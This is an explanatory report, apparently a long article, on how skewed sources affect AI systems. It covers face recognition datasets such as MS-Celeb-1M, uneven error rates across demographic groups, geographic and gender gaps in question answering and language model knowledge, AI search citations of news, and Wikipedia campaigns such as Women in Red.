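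Publicity affected who had a Freebase entry, and the ranking then favours those with the most publicity. But someone with slightly under 30 mentions could still reach the top 100,000, because more than 90% of the million names had fewer than 30. Many of those included were therefore not celebrities in the ordinary sense. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021), a critical investigation of the dataset, found images of 798 journalists in it.

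Guo and colleagues chose famous people because users search for them and the web has plenty of pictures of them. That makes sense for a celebrity recogniser, but other researchers later used the images to train general face recognition systems, for which the relevant population is much wider.

The team did correct for fame in their test set. Picking people in proportion to their mentions would have drawn fewer than 10% from the bottom 90% of the list, so they raised each person's mention count to the power of 1/√5, or about 0.45. This made a person with a million mentions about 105 times as likely to be chosen as someone with 30, rather than 33,000 times, and the bottom 90% supplied about a quarter of the test set. The training images instead had a hard cut-off at 100,000 people.

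#### Does scale guarantee diversity?

Guo and colleagues did not balance the list by gender, nationality or profession, and argued that its diversity "is guaranteed by the large scale". Scale does add variety, and the list covers more than 200 countries and regions (the text also gives 2,000, which must be an error). But a larger sample from a skewed source has the same skew. If a group makes up 1% of the source, a random sample of 1,000 people includes about ten of its members, and a sample of 100,000 includes about 1,000. A model can learn more from 1,000 people than from ten, but the group still accounts for only 1% of the errors that training is meant to reduce.

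MS-Celeb-1M took its people from the top of a ranking by fame, so going further down the ranking would have changed the mix by adding less famous people. At best, the mix would have approached that of Freebase, which was itself skewed.

It is unclear whether MS-Celeb-1M contains more men or more women. Guo and colleagues report more women than men in its list of a million names, and suggest that the mix of professions might explain this. Their count leaves out people whose gender Freebase did not record, and it covers the whole list, not just the 100,000 people with images. The result is surprising because women made up only 11.6% of the Freebase sample that Wagner and colleagues studied, although that sample excluded living people. Harvey calls the data "overwhelmingly white and male" but gives no figures.

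#### Withdrawal and reuse

Microsoft took down the dataset's website in spring 2019, after an investigation by the *Financial Times* that drew on Harvey's research, but copies were already circulating. By 10 June, people had downloaded one copy 44 times from a file-sharing site, and a face recognition competition that October offered entrants a 25-gigabyte version. In November, Microsoft researchers posted a paper that used the data.

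Images from MS-Celeb-1M also remain in use in Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test of racial bias. RFW has four groups of 3,000 people: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Its creators assigned people to groups using race scores from Face++, a commercial face analysis service. Linghu and colleagues still used RFW in 2026, after correcting the entries of a few people who appeared in more than one group.

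### Gender classification

Studies of unequal accuracy cover both gender classification, which labels a face as a woman's or a man's, and identity matching, which checks whether two faces belong to the same person. Skewed data affects these tasks differently, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

The best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on official portraits of politicians. All three were more accurate for men than for women and for lighter skin than for darker skin. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Because the study tested finished products, it could not establish that their training data caused these differences.

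In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) tested that explanation more directly. They collected 108,501 images, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and aimed for similar numbers from seven racial groups. After collecting a first random batch, they estimated the racial mix of each country's photographs and adjusted how many to take from each country. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe.

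They then trained the same type of model on FairFace and on three older datasets: UTKFace, which came from the web and earlier collections; LFWA+, a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with added labels; and CelebA, about 200,000 images of celebrities. They tested every model on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The table shows the percentage of people whose gender each model classified correctly:

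| Training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | East Asian men | East Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFWA+ | 94.6 | 68.0 | 97.4 | 43.2 | 82.6 | 68.4 |
| CelebA | 82.9 | 95.8 | 81.9 | 91.9 | 65.3 | 93.9 |
| UTKFace | 92.6 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 79.5 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| FairFace | 96.7 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 93.9 |

The model trained on news photographs misclassified the gender of more than half of Black women and nearly a third of white women, but classified almost all Black men correctly. It evidently classified too many faces as male. The model trained on CelebA, which has more women than men, classified too many as female. The ratio of women to men in the training data therefore seems to affect accuracy for every race, with a further gap between races.

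The experiment is also evidence against relying on dataset size. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images classified 92.6% of people correctly on average, compared with 87.0% for the one trained on CelebA. Balance may not explain the whole difference, because FairFace also has more ordinary people and more casual snapshots than a celebrity dataset.

FairFace left some gaps. For example, its model correctly classified only 83.3% of children under ten. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) found that models trained on FairFace still had significant disparities between groups. Training on a new dataset with a more even mix of groups made the results much more consistent but modestly reduced overall accuracy.

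### False matches in current systems

An identity matcher turns each face into an embedding, scores how similar two embeddings are, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can falsely match two strangers or fail to match two photographs of the same person.

The US standards institute NIST tests matchers that developers submit, and mostly uses official photographs of good quality. To measure false matches, it compares strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which is harder than telling apart the random pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives these rates for one algorithm at a single threshold:

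| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

Such rates matter most when a system searches a database, because it compares one face with many. If a database contained 1,000 Nigerian women over 65, a search for another woman from that group would produce about 14 false matches. A search for a young Polish man among 1,000 others from his group would produce a false match about 6% of the time.

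Face recognition algorithms vary widely in how much their false alarm rates differ between demographic groups. In NIST's search tests, one algorithm raised false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The database had 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so the algorithm itself accounts for a factor of roughly 60. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST generally finds more false matches among Asian and African people, women, the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. It also notes that some developers have reduced the differences since 2019.

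False face recognition matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, partly because false alarms were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Neither example shows what data the systems were trained on.

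NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in training data as one possible cause of unequal false match rates. A model trained on few faces from a group may not learn to tell its members apart, and so may give different people in the group high similarity scores. In NIST's 2019 results, false match rates were generally higher for people from East Asia and Africa, but some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for Europeans. This fits the explanation, since Chinese developers may well have trained on more Chinese faces, but NIST compared finished algorithms and could not isolate the effect of the data.

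Missed matches vary much less between groups than false matches do, and they often result from how the photograph was taken. A camera may under-expose dark skin or catch a tall person at an awkward angle, and more balanced training data would not correct these faults in the image.

### Retraining matchers on balanced faces

Experiments that change the training data provide better evidence about causes. *Frequency Matters* (2025) trained one face recognition model on a dataset balanced across four ethnic groups and others on versions with one group left out. Accuracy fell sharply for whichever group was missing. The gap between groups usually widened, but leaving out Caucasian faces narrowed it by making the model much worse on Caucasians, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

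Leaving a group out entirely is an extreme case. Linghu and colleagues made a more realistic comparison, between a balanced dataset of 1.3 million images and a larger, unbalanced one. They measured inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. These are the results for a standard model on RFW and on a second test, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW):

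| Training data | Test | True matches found | Inequality in false matches | Inequality in missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | RFW | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Balanced | RFW | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Unbalanced | BFW | 74.9% | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Balanced | BFW | 76.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |

With balanced data, inequality in false matches fell by almost half on BFW but did not change on RFW. Inequality in missed matches was higher on both tests. The unbalanced dataset's larger size might explain some of these differences.

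The RFW result is weak evidence either way because it may be based on only 11 false matches. The paper's false-match scores on RFW are all very close to multiples of 1/33, as they would be if a test with four groups had 11 false matches in total. If so, a score of 0.64 could mean eight false matches in one group and one in each of the other three, and moving one false match to another group could change the score by 0.06 or more.

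Whether a change appears to make a system fairer can depend on the measure used. When Linghu and colleagues trained a larger network on the balanced data, its average accuracy on RFW rose from 95.4% to 96.0%, and accuracy varied less between groups. But inequality in false matches rose from 0.64 to 0.88 on RFW and from 0.44 to 0.64 on BFW. The accuracy figures are based on a separate threshold for each group, whereas a deployed system normally applies one threshold to everyone. Many older studies of balanced training used accuracy with separate thresholds, the more flattering measure.

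Changing how a model learns can help as well. Linghu and colleagues added a penalty that pushes apart the most similar-looking strangers within each ethnic group. With the larger network and balanced data, this cut inequality in false matches on BFW from 0.64 to 0.34. With unbalanced data they also gave each image a weight:

weight = total images ÷ (number of groups × images of this group)

With four groups, an image gets a weight of 5 if its group supplies 5% of the data, and about 0.36 if its group supplies 70%. Together, the penalty and weights reduced inequality on BFW from 0.82 to 0.66, but balanced data reduced it to 0.44 without them.

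Whether a dataset has equal numbers of faces from each group also depends on how the groups are defined. A dataset with as many African faces as Caucasian ones could draw most of the African faces from one country, and four groups leave no obvious place for many Latin Americans or Middle Easterners. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that some images in a group contribute more than others to accuracy on that group. It proposes placing faces on a continuous scale and shows that datasets can be unbalanced on that scale.

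Organisations that use face recognition can reduce false matches without retraining the model. NIST advises them to base the match threshold on the group with the highest false match rate. This protects that group, but the system then misses more true matches for everyone.

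## Question answering and language models

The people in well-known question answering tests are mostly men, and many are American or British, so an average score is a poor measure of how well a system answers questions about anyone else. Language models recall famous people and widely covered topics better than obscure ones. In several tests, models had weaker knowledge of Africa and Asia, though other tests found no such gap. There is little direct evidence on whether models have less knowledge about women than about men. Search tools can supply facts that a model lacks, but in a test on Latin American news, models with search returned even fewer local outlets than ordinary search engines.

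### Who the test questions are about

A question answering dataset is a collection of questions with correct answers, which researchers use to train systems and to test them. Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, examined four in English. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, SQuAD has questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia articles, QB follows an undergraduate curriculum, and TriviaQA contains popular trivia. Google software linked the people in the questions and answers to Wikidata, which supplied their gender, nationality and profession. These are the figures for the test questions that involve a person:

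| Dataset | Involve a woman | Involve an American | Involve a Briton | Number involving a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27.6% | 58.7% | 15.8% | 234 |
| QB | 9.9% | 26.3% | 17.7% | about 125 |
| SQuAD | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% | about 59 |
| TriviaQA | 20.3% | 30.9% | 41.3% | about 930 |

Women's share among the people in Natural Questions is close to the 28.7% that Kronk counted in Wikidata, probably because so many of the searches are about film, television and music. SQuAD's test questions are mostly about politicians and scientists.

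Gor and colleagues then ran a leading system of the time on each dataset. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 82.1% of the questions about women, 71.0% of those about men, and only 23.7% of the 38 that involved both. Some questions were harder for reasons unrelated to gender, so the team used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The features included whether a question began with "who", how closely its wording matched the source text, and whether the person appeared more than twice in the training data.

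After this adjustment, being about a woman or a man made no significant difference, although questions that involved both remained harder. Nationality had no significant effect in any of the datasets even before adjustment. Profession did have a significant effect, with science questions harder than average in Natural Questions and QB but not in TriviaQA.

The paper describes its result as an absence of evidence, and the sample sizes support that caution. With only about 59 questions involving women in SQuAD, a gap of ten percentage points could easily go undetected. The analysis also merged nationalities with fewer than 15 questions into one group, so it can't show how the systems did on most countries. And because the women in Natural Questions are so often entertainers, the systems could do well on questions about women overall but poorly on those about women scientists.

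Adjusting for how often people appear in the training data may also understate the harm. In QB, the odds of a correct answer were nearly seven times as high for people who appeared more than twice in the training data, other things being equal. If a group rarely appears in that data, the adjustment removes some of the group's disadvantage from the estimate.

### Mapping a dataset onto countries

Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Dataset Geography*, developed a method that covers places and organisations as well as people, and compares a dataset with where its language's speakers live:

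1. Find the names in the dataset.
2. Link each name to its Wikidata entry.
3. Look up the associated countries. For a person, these are the countries of birth, death and citizenship. For an organisation, they are where it is located or has its headquarters.
4. Calculate the share of entities associated with countries where many people speak the language.

Albert Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States. Marie Curie would count for Poland and France but not for the Russian Empire, because the method ignores countries that no longer exist.

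| English questions from | Entities associated with English-speaking countries | Countries with no entities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | 53% | 80 |

A dataset with questions only about Britain could score 100% on the first measure, so Faisal and colleagues also compared the English-speaking countries with each other. India ranks third in Natural Questions but only seventh in SQuAD. They found that all four datasets have too few entities from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They call Natural Questions an exemplar of a representative dataset, which seems generous given that most of its questions about people involve Americans.

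A country's total economic output predicted its presence in these datasets better than its population did. GDP explained 51% to 56% of the variation between countries, and population 27% to 40%.

The source of the text also affects which places a dataset represents. MasakhaNER, a name recognition dataset for African languages, uses local sources. Over 80% of the entities in its Dholuo section are related to Kenya, but only about 17% of those in its Swahili section are related to the main Swahili-speaking countries and their neighbours. Some of that shortfall may come from the method, because a Tanzanian official without a Wikidata entry can't be mapped to a country.

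Knowing a dataset's language is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. English is an official language in dozens of countries, but according to *AtlasNLP* (2026), the United States, Britain and India account for about half of the English-language dataset records that can be assigned to a country.

### How an average hides errors

Suppose that a test has 90 questions about Americans and 10 about everyone else. A model has 95% accuracy on the American questions and 60% on the others:

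overall accuracy = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

The model's overall score looks good, even though it gets 40% of questions about non-Americans wrong, compared with 5% of questions about Americans. A second model with 97% accuracy on Americans and 45% on non-Americans would rank higher, with an overall score of 91.8%. If the two groups counted equally, the first model would score 77.5% and the second 71%.

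Reporting the groups separately would reveal the problem, but ten questions are too few to measure it. A model that gets six of the ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 26% and 88%.

Recent tests have the same weakness. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) audits SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, and counts 362 questions (8.4%) about the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced that cluster to one contributor. A model that had learned the founding dates of Colombian municipalities could therefore get nearly a third of the Global South questions right. The rest of the Global South accounts for 234 questions, or 5.4% of the test.

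*ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can produce complete lists of facts, draws 78% of its questions from Wikipedia content about North America. Models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content, but this hardly affects their overall scores. Translating a test doesn't remove the geographic skew. Zahra and colleagues cite an analysis that found 84.9% of the geographic questions in Global MMLU, a test available in many languages, focus on North America or Europe.

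### How skew reaches a language model's answers

A skewed test can hide a model's errors, but it doesn't cause them. Skewed sources can affect the answers themselves in several ways, and each needs different evidence:

- Training text: language models learn from very large collections of text that include Wikipedia and news, so they see more about the people whom those sources cover. Researchers can measure this by counting who appears in the text. To show that it changes the answers, they would have to train similar models on different mixes of text.
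- Recall: a model is more likely to reproduce a fact that its training text repeated often. Researchers can test this by turning search off and comparing accuracy on common and rare subjects.
- Retrieval: many systems look up Wikidata, Wikipedia or recent news before they answer. Researchers can record which sources a system uses and compare the same model's answers with and without search.

The developers of the leading models don't publish their training text, so outside researchers mostly study recall and retrieval.

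### Recall depends on how much text exists

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the references were real and correctly described. They used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

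quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

In a simpler straight-line version, a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher, while a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher. On those figures, a topic with a hundredth as many works would score about 0.16 lower, and a model would need to be roughly five times as large to make up the difference.

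The curve flattens near the top, so the gap between the common topic and the rarer one should narrow as models become very good. Once quality on the common topic reached 0.95, quality on the rarer topic would be only about 0.04 lower. However, Smith and colleagues compared academic topics, and people or countries may not follow the same curve.

Whether a language model knows about a person seems to depend more on how much text there is about them than on what they have achieved. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, without search, what they knew about 4,685 people, projects and other subjects. Another model graded the answers, and counted a subject as recognised only if the answer contained a correct, specific fact that the question had not given away. Every model recognised the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. On average, 40% of the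 models recognised a working researcher, but only 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rate for invented people was at most 2%, so guessing had little effect on the results.

The models recognised medallists with careers in the United States more often than those who worked in countries where English is uncommon. The cause might be a shortage of English text about the second group or a difference in the two groups' work, since the American group consisted of people in academic and industry careers. Among researchers, citation counts and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition, so two scientists with equally influential work can have very different chances of being recognised.

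### Recall by country and gender

Early results suggested a large divide between countries. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now well out of date, on statements from different regions. Accuracy was on average 29.5% higher for the Global North, and it was highest for North America in nearly every experiment. The gap remained when the models could retrieve documents.

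Later tests give conflicting results on which places models answer questions about most accurately. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B answered 66% of questions about Africa correctly, compared with 59% of those about Europe. The test had 341 questions about Africa and 4,288 about Europe, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions about Africa may have been easier, because quiz writers tend to ask about a distant continent's best-known facts and save the obscure ones for places closer to home.

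*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models did best on questions in English or another Western language, but sometimes did better on questions about India, China and Japan than on questions about Germany or Spain. A model's skill in a language and its knowledge of the countries where people speak it therefore need separate tests.

Language models' knowledge also varies among countries that share a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on the vocabulary of each country. Eight of them scored highest on Spain's. On average, Colombia and Mexico came next, and Equatorial Guinea and Chile came last. Chile is one of the richer countries in the group, so wealth alone can't explain the order. Some of the scores also reflect how readily a model accepted expressions as genuine. Claude Haiku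 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries because it accepted almost none, although it was usually right when it did.

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models estimated a survey result for countries around the world. Their errors were smaller for richer countries, but GDP per person explained only 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model.

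There is much less evidence about gender. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 recognised scholars unevenly by gender and geography, and recognised highly cited scholars more often. To isolate the effect of gender, a test would have to compare women and men in the same field who have similar amounts of text written about them. Even if that test found no gap, models would still answer questions about women less accurately overall if less text about women exists.

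### Whom models name as experts

A model can have accurate information about many women scientists and still list mostly men when asked for experts. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, the first of three studies with that title, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists. The models, which are now old, came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families. They reproduced the male majority in physics and named too many white scholars and too few Asian ones.

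Espín-Noboa and Méndez repeated the exercise with 22 newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They sent each request twice a day for 31 days, matched the names to the publication records of the American Physical Society, and inferred gender from first names. They compared each list with the field using a parity score:

parity = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between each group's share of the list and its share of the field)

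If women were 15% of physicists but 5% of the people on a list, both women's and men's shares would be off by 10 points, and the parity score would be 0.90. A list can therefore score high even if it leaves out two-thirds of the women one would expect. A list that matched the field would still be 85% men.

The proprietary models, both from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, had higher gender parity than the open ones, but parity did not increase with model size. When the researchers asked for 100 women, fewer of the names belonged to real physicists in the records, while asking for 100 men made little difference. This drop doesn't necessarily show poorer recall of individual women, because in a field with far fewer women than men, a list of 100 women has to include less prominent people.

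Turning on web search for the Gemini models reduced the gender and ethnic diversity of the lists, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Asking for a diverse list increased diversity but somewhat reduced accuracy.

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models in six academic fields. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as a doctoral student in Ecuador looking for an adviser. The choice of country explained 31% of the variation in how geographically diverse the resulting lists of academics were, while the choice of model explained only 2%. The language of the prompt made almost no difference. More capable models gave more accurate lists, but not more representative ones.

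Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues also measured how often the recommended scholars worked in the user's country. Compared with prompts set in Germany, the rate was about 30 percentage points lower for Ecuador and 18 points higher for Japan. The prompts did not ask for local scholars, and Ecuador has fewer to recommend, so a low rate isn't necessarily an error. But a student in Quito who relied on these lists would find fewer local advisers than a student in Tokyo would.

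Not every study has found that models add to the skew already present in a field. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models to recommend academic papers. The recommended authors' gender, race and country did not differ significantly from the mix among scholars, and the share from developing countries was slightly higher. Models may favour famous names less when asked for papers rather than people, since a prominent paper can have little-known authors.

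### Whose news AI search cites

About 10% of people surveyed in 48 countries get news from AI chatbots, up from 7% a year earlier, according to research cited by Kerche, Hafner and colleagues in *Web search in Latin America* (2026). To test which outlets those users would see, they turned each of 1,901 GDELT events from nine Latin American countries into a question and sent the questions to three search engines and four language models with web search. They varied the question's language and the user's location, making 49,207 requests in all.

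For people searching in their own country and language, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share, from 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o-mini to 11.6 lower for Perplexity's Sonar, which would leave Sonar's share at about 30%. GPT-4o-mini's share was not significantly lower than Google's alone, and it returned more domestic news than Google in Peru and El Salvador.

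The absolute shares probably overstate the skew toward foreign outlets. About 40% of the events involved more than one country, so an outlet counted as foreign may have been local to another country in the story. This affects both search engines and models, so it matters less when comparing them.

Kerche and colleagues also measured how often a system relies on the same outlets. Their measure uses the chance that two outlets match when one is drawn at random from each of two randomly chosen responses. If that chance is 1%, the system has an "effective number" of 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 outlets. For English questions about a single country, every model had a lower effective number than the search engines. For questions in the local language, Grok 3 had a higher effective number than the search engines, while GPT-4o-mini and Sonar had lower ones.

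Countries with more registered websites generally had a larger share of domestic results. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries whose average domestic share exceeded 50% for every system. Their advantage was already present in ordinary search results, so changing the language model would not remove it. The models tested were small or old by late 2026, and newer ones may choose sources differently.

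AI citations are concentrated outside Latin America too. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI systems' citations of news sites with the sites' web traffic. They measured concentration as the sum of squared percentage market shares, so two outlets with 50% each would score 5,000 and a single outlet with 100% would score 10,000. Citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic across the systems, and the effect was strongest in countries whose audiences were spread across many owners. AI systems also cited state-controlled outlets more when users wrote in the language of the outlets' country, so citing more local sources does not always mean citing more independent ones.

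In a study of whose news gets attention, Carragher and Carley took ownership records for news outlets from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They reported results only for the 77 countries with at least five identified owners, which excluded countries with sparse records.

AI search systems differ widely in how much they concentrate their news citations on a few outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. A company can therefore build AI search that draws on a much wider range of outlets than OpenAI's models did, although these figures are now more than a year old.

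Kerche and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the answers, so having fewer local sources doesn't prove that the answers are worse. They cite an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which Google search slightly improved Gemini's accuracy on questions about local cultures but also made it more likely to choose stereotyped answers. Kerche and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models answered 61.6% of questions about recent news correctly when all the source documents were in English, and 57.6% when the documents were in several languages. Translating local coverage before the model reads it may therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

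### Forecasting questions made from news

Researchers test how well language models predict events by asking them about events that happened after their training ended. Writing these questions by hand is slow, so many teams have a language model write them from news articles. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used articles from July and August 2024 and a list of preferred outlets that included the Associated Press. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated up to three questions from each article in a large public archive of global news.

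When questions are generated from news, the choice of outlets determines which countries they cover. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) sorted its questions into 12 topics, including Gaza, Iran and US government policy. It found little repetition, as 70% of the question pairs it compared were completely different. But varied questions can still concern only a few countries, as when a hundred distinct questions about court cases are all about American courts.

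The country mix then affects measured skill as it does in a factual test. Forecasting studies often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on 80 questions about the United States and 0.25 on 20 about other countries. Its overall score is 0.13, which looks respectable even though the model has shown no skill outside the United States. With equal numbers of questions from the two groups, it would score 0.175.

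*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that questions written from news articles also lean towards events that happened, because journalists rarely report that nothing happened. This bias may be stronger for countries that the foreign press covers only in a crisis. If English-language papers mention Burkina Faso mainly when violence increases, a model could do well on questions about the country just by predicting violence.

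*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether two older models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, could predict if conflicts would escalate, using 30 cases for each country. Llama predicted escalation every time for seven countries with little news coverage, including Burkina Faso, Somalia and Yemen. Because the cases included quiet periods, it was right in only 53 of 210, or 25%. The same answers would all have been correct on questions written only from reports of escalation. GPT-4o missed every escalation in four countries with heavy news coverage.

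The choice of score can disguise such failures. For South Sudan, where 9 of the 30 cases escalated, Llama got an F1 of 0.46 by always predicting escalation. This showed no skill, because its predictions were right 30% of the time, the same rate at which escalation occurred. When the researchers supplied evidence about each case, its F1 fell to 0.24, a drop that exaggerates the harm done by the evidence. Llama's predictions of escalation were still right 25% of the time, though it missed seven of the nine escalations.

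*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving language models extra news improves their answers on some subjects and worsens them on others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest report. Both mistakes seem more likely for countries that few outlets cover, because a model is less likely to find a second report that corrects the first.

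## Adding missing people, rebalancing samples and documenting gaps

Volunteers can add missing people to Wikipedia and Wikidata, researchers can rebalance the samples they draw, and dataset makers can document who is in the data. Only new entries add people the sources lack, and volunteers write them slowly. Rebalancing is quick, but it either discards examples or relies more heavily on a few. Documentation helps users judge whether a dataset suits their purpose, but it does not change the dataset's makeup. From December 2027, EU law will require "sufficiently representative" data for some AI systems, which does not always mean equal numbers from each group.

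### Women in Red

Women in Red is a volunteer group that writes Wikipedia articles about women. It is named after the red links that mark unwritten articles. Its members list missing articles and hold events where newcomers learn to write them. When the group began in July 2015, about 15% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women. The share reached 16.8% by December 2016, after members had added over 45,000 articles, and 20.3% by March 2026.

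It is hard to tell how much of this rise the group caused. The group created about 175,000 articles in its first five years. If these were all biographies that nobody else would have written, women's share without them would now be about 13%, lower than in 2014. A fall of that size seems unlikely, so other editors would probably have written many of these articles eventually, and some may not be biographies.

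In the study of American biology professors, editors affiliated with the group wrote 78 of the 197 biographies of women. Without those 78, 5.7% of the women would have a page, compared with 7.5% of the men, so the group's work is enough to explain why women overtook men in the share with a page.

English Wikipedia still has about 1.25 million more biographies of men than of women. The group averaged 35,000 articles a year over its first five years. At that rate, closing the gap would take 36 years even if nobody wrote another biography of a man.

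Adding women to the encyclopedia raises their share of a mined dataset by less, because new entries still have to match people in the news. Under the invented rates used earlier, women in the knowledge base are 0.7 times as likely as men to be in the news and 0.9 times as likely to get a correct link. At those rates, raising women's share of the knowledge base from 15.5% to 20.3% raises their share of the dataset from 10.4% to 13.8%. Even this smaller gain assumes that the news mentions the newly added women as often as those who already had entries.

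### The limit set by published coverage

Editors can't add everyone they consider important, because entries in both Wikipedia and Wikidata need published references. Suppose that 1,000 women and 4,000 men in some field have enough published coverage to qualify, and that 400 of the women and 2,400 of the men have entries. Women are 14.3% of the entries. A campaign that added every remaining eligible woman would raise their share to 29.4%. That share would fall to 20% once other editors added the remaining eligible men, because women are 20% of the people with enough coverage. To raise it further, someone has to publish more about women, for example in newspapers or biographical dictionaries.

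The same limit applies to campaigns about under-covered countries, such as Wikipedia Asian Month, an annual drive to write about Asia. There is much less evidence about their effects than about those of Women in Red. The coverage gap is large. *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project*, a news report described below, cites a 2013 finding by the Oxford Internet Institute that Wikipedia had more coverage of Germany than of Africa and South America combined.

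References need not be in English, but an editor has to be able to find and read them, which is hard if a country's newspapers are not online. Importing a national library's catalogue could add many people at once, but it would also add the library's own skew.

### An atlas outside Wikipedia

According to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, the British broadcaster is raising funds for a separate project called Mappa Mundi. It is an interactive atlas of overlooked knowledge, developed with the University of Cambridge. The project began by covering women's successes and the limits placed on them around the world, and Darwin College, part of the university, reports that the scope has since broadened.

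The project has no measured effects yet. Its effect on AI datasets will depend partly on whether the atlas publishes its facts in a machine-readable form that software can easily use, under an open licence, with links to Wikidata's identifiers. Without these, an atlas of stories and maps would reach human readers but few mined datasets. It could still help indirectly if Wikipedia's editors accepted it as a reference.

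### Objections to editing campaigns

In the University of Cambridge's *Mapping the world of great women and their incredible stories*, Toksvig argues that Wikipedia's test of who is "notable" fails eminent women. Her example is the physicist Donna Strickland, who had no article until she won a Nobel Prize. On this view, campaigns like Women in Red work within a rule that is part of the problem.

The argument for the rule is that references let readers check what an article says, which matters especially for articles about living people. According to the news report on Mappa Mundi, a 2025 paper found that articles on Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-powered alternative to Wikipedia, were 13 times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite sources that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted. This is a reason not to abandon source rules altogether, but Wikipedia could still accept a wider range of good sources,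 such as recorded oral histories.

Others worry that campaigns lower the standard for women. In academic biology, women are now more likely than men with a similar h-index to have a Wikipedia page. Editors may be accepting women too readily, or they may still be overlooking qualified men. But the sociologist Francesca Tripodi followed Wikipedia's deletion debates for years and found that editors proposed deleting articles about women who met the criteria. Tripodi credits networks like Women in Red with saving such articles. Campaigns can also skew coverage of women toward groups such as professors, who are easier to list and document than market traders.

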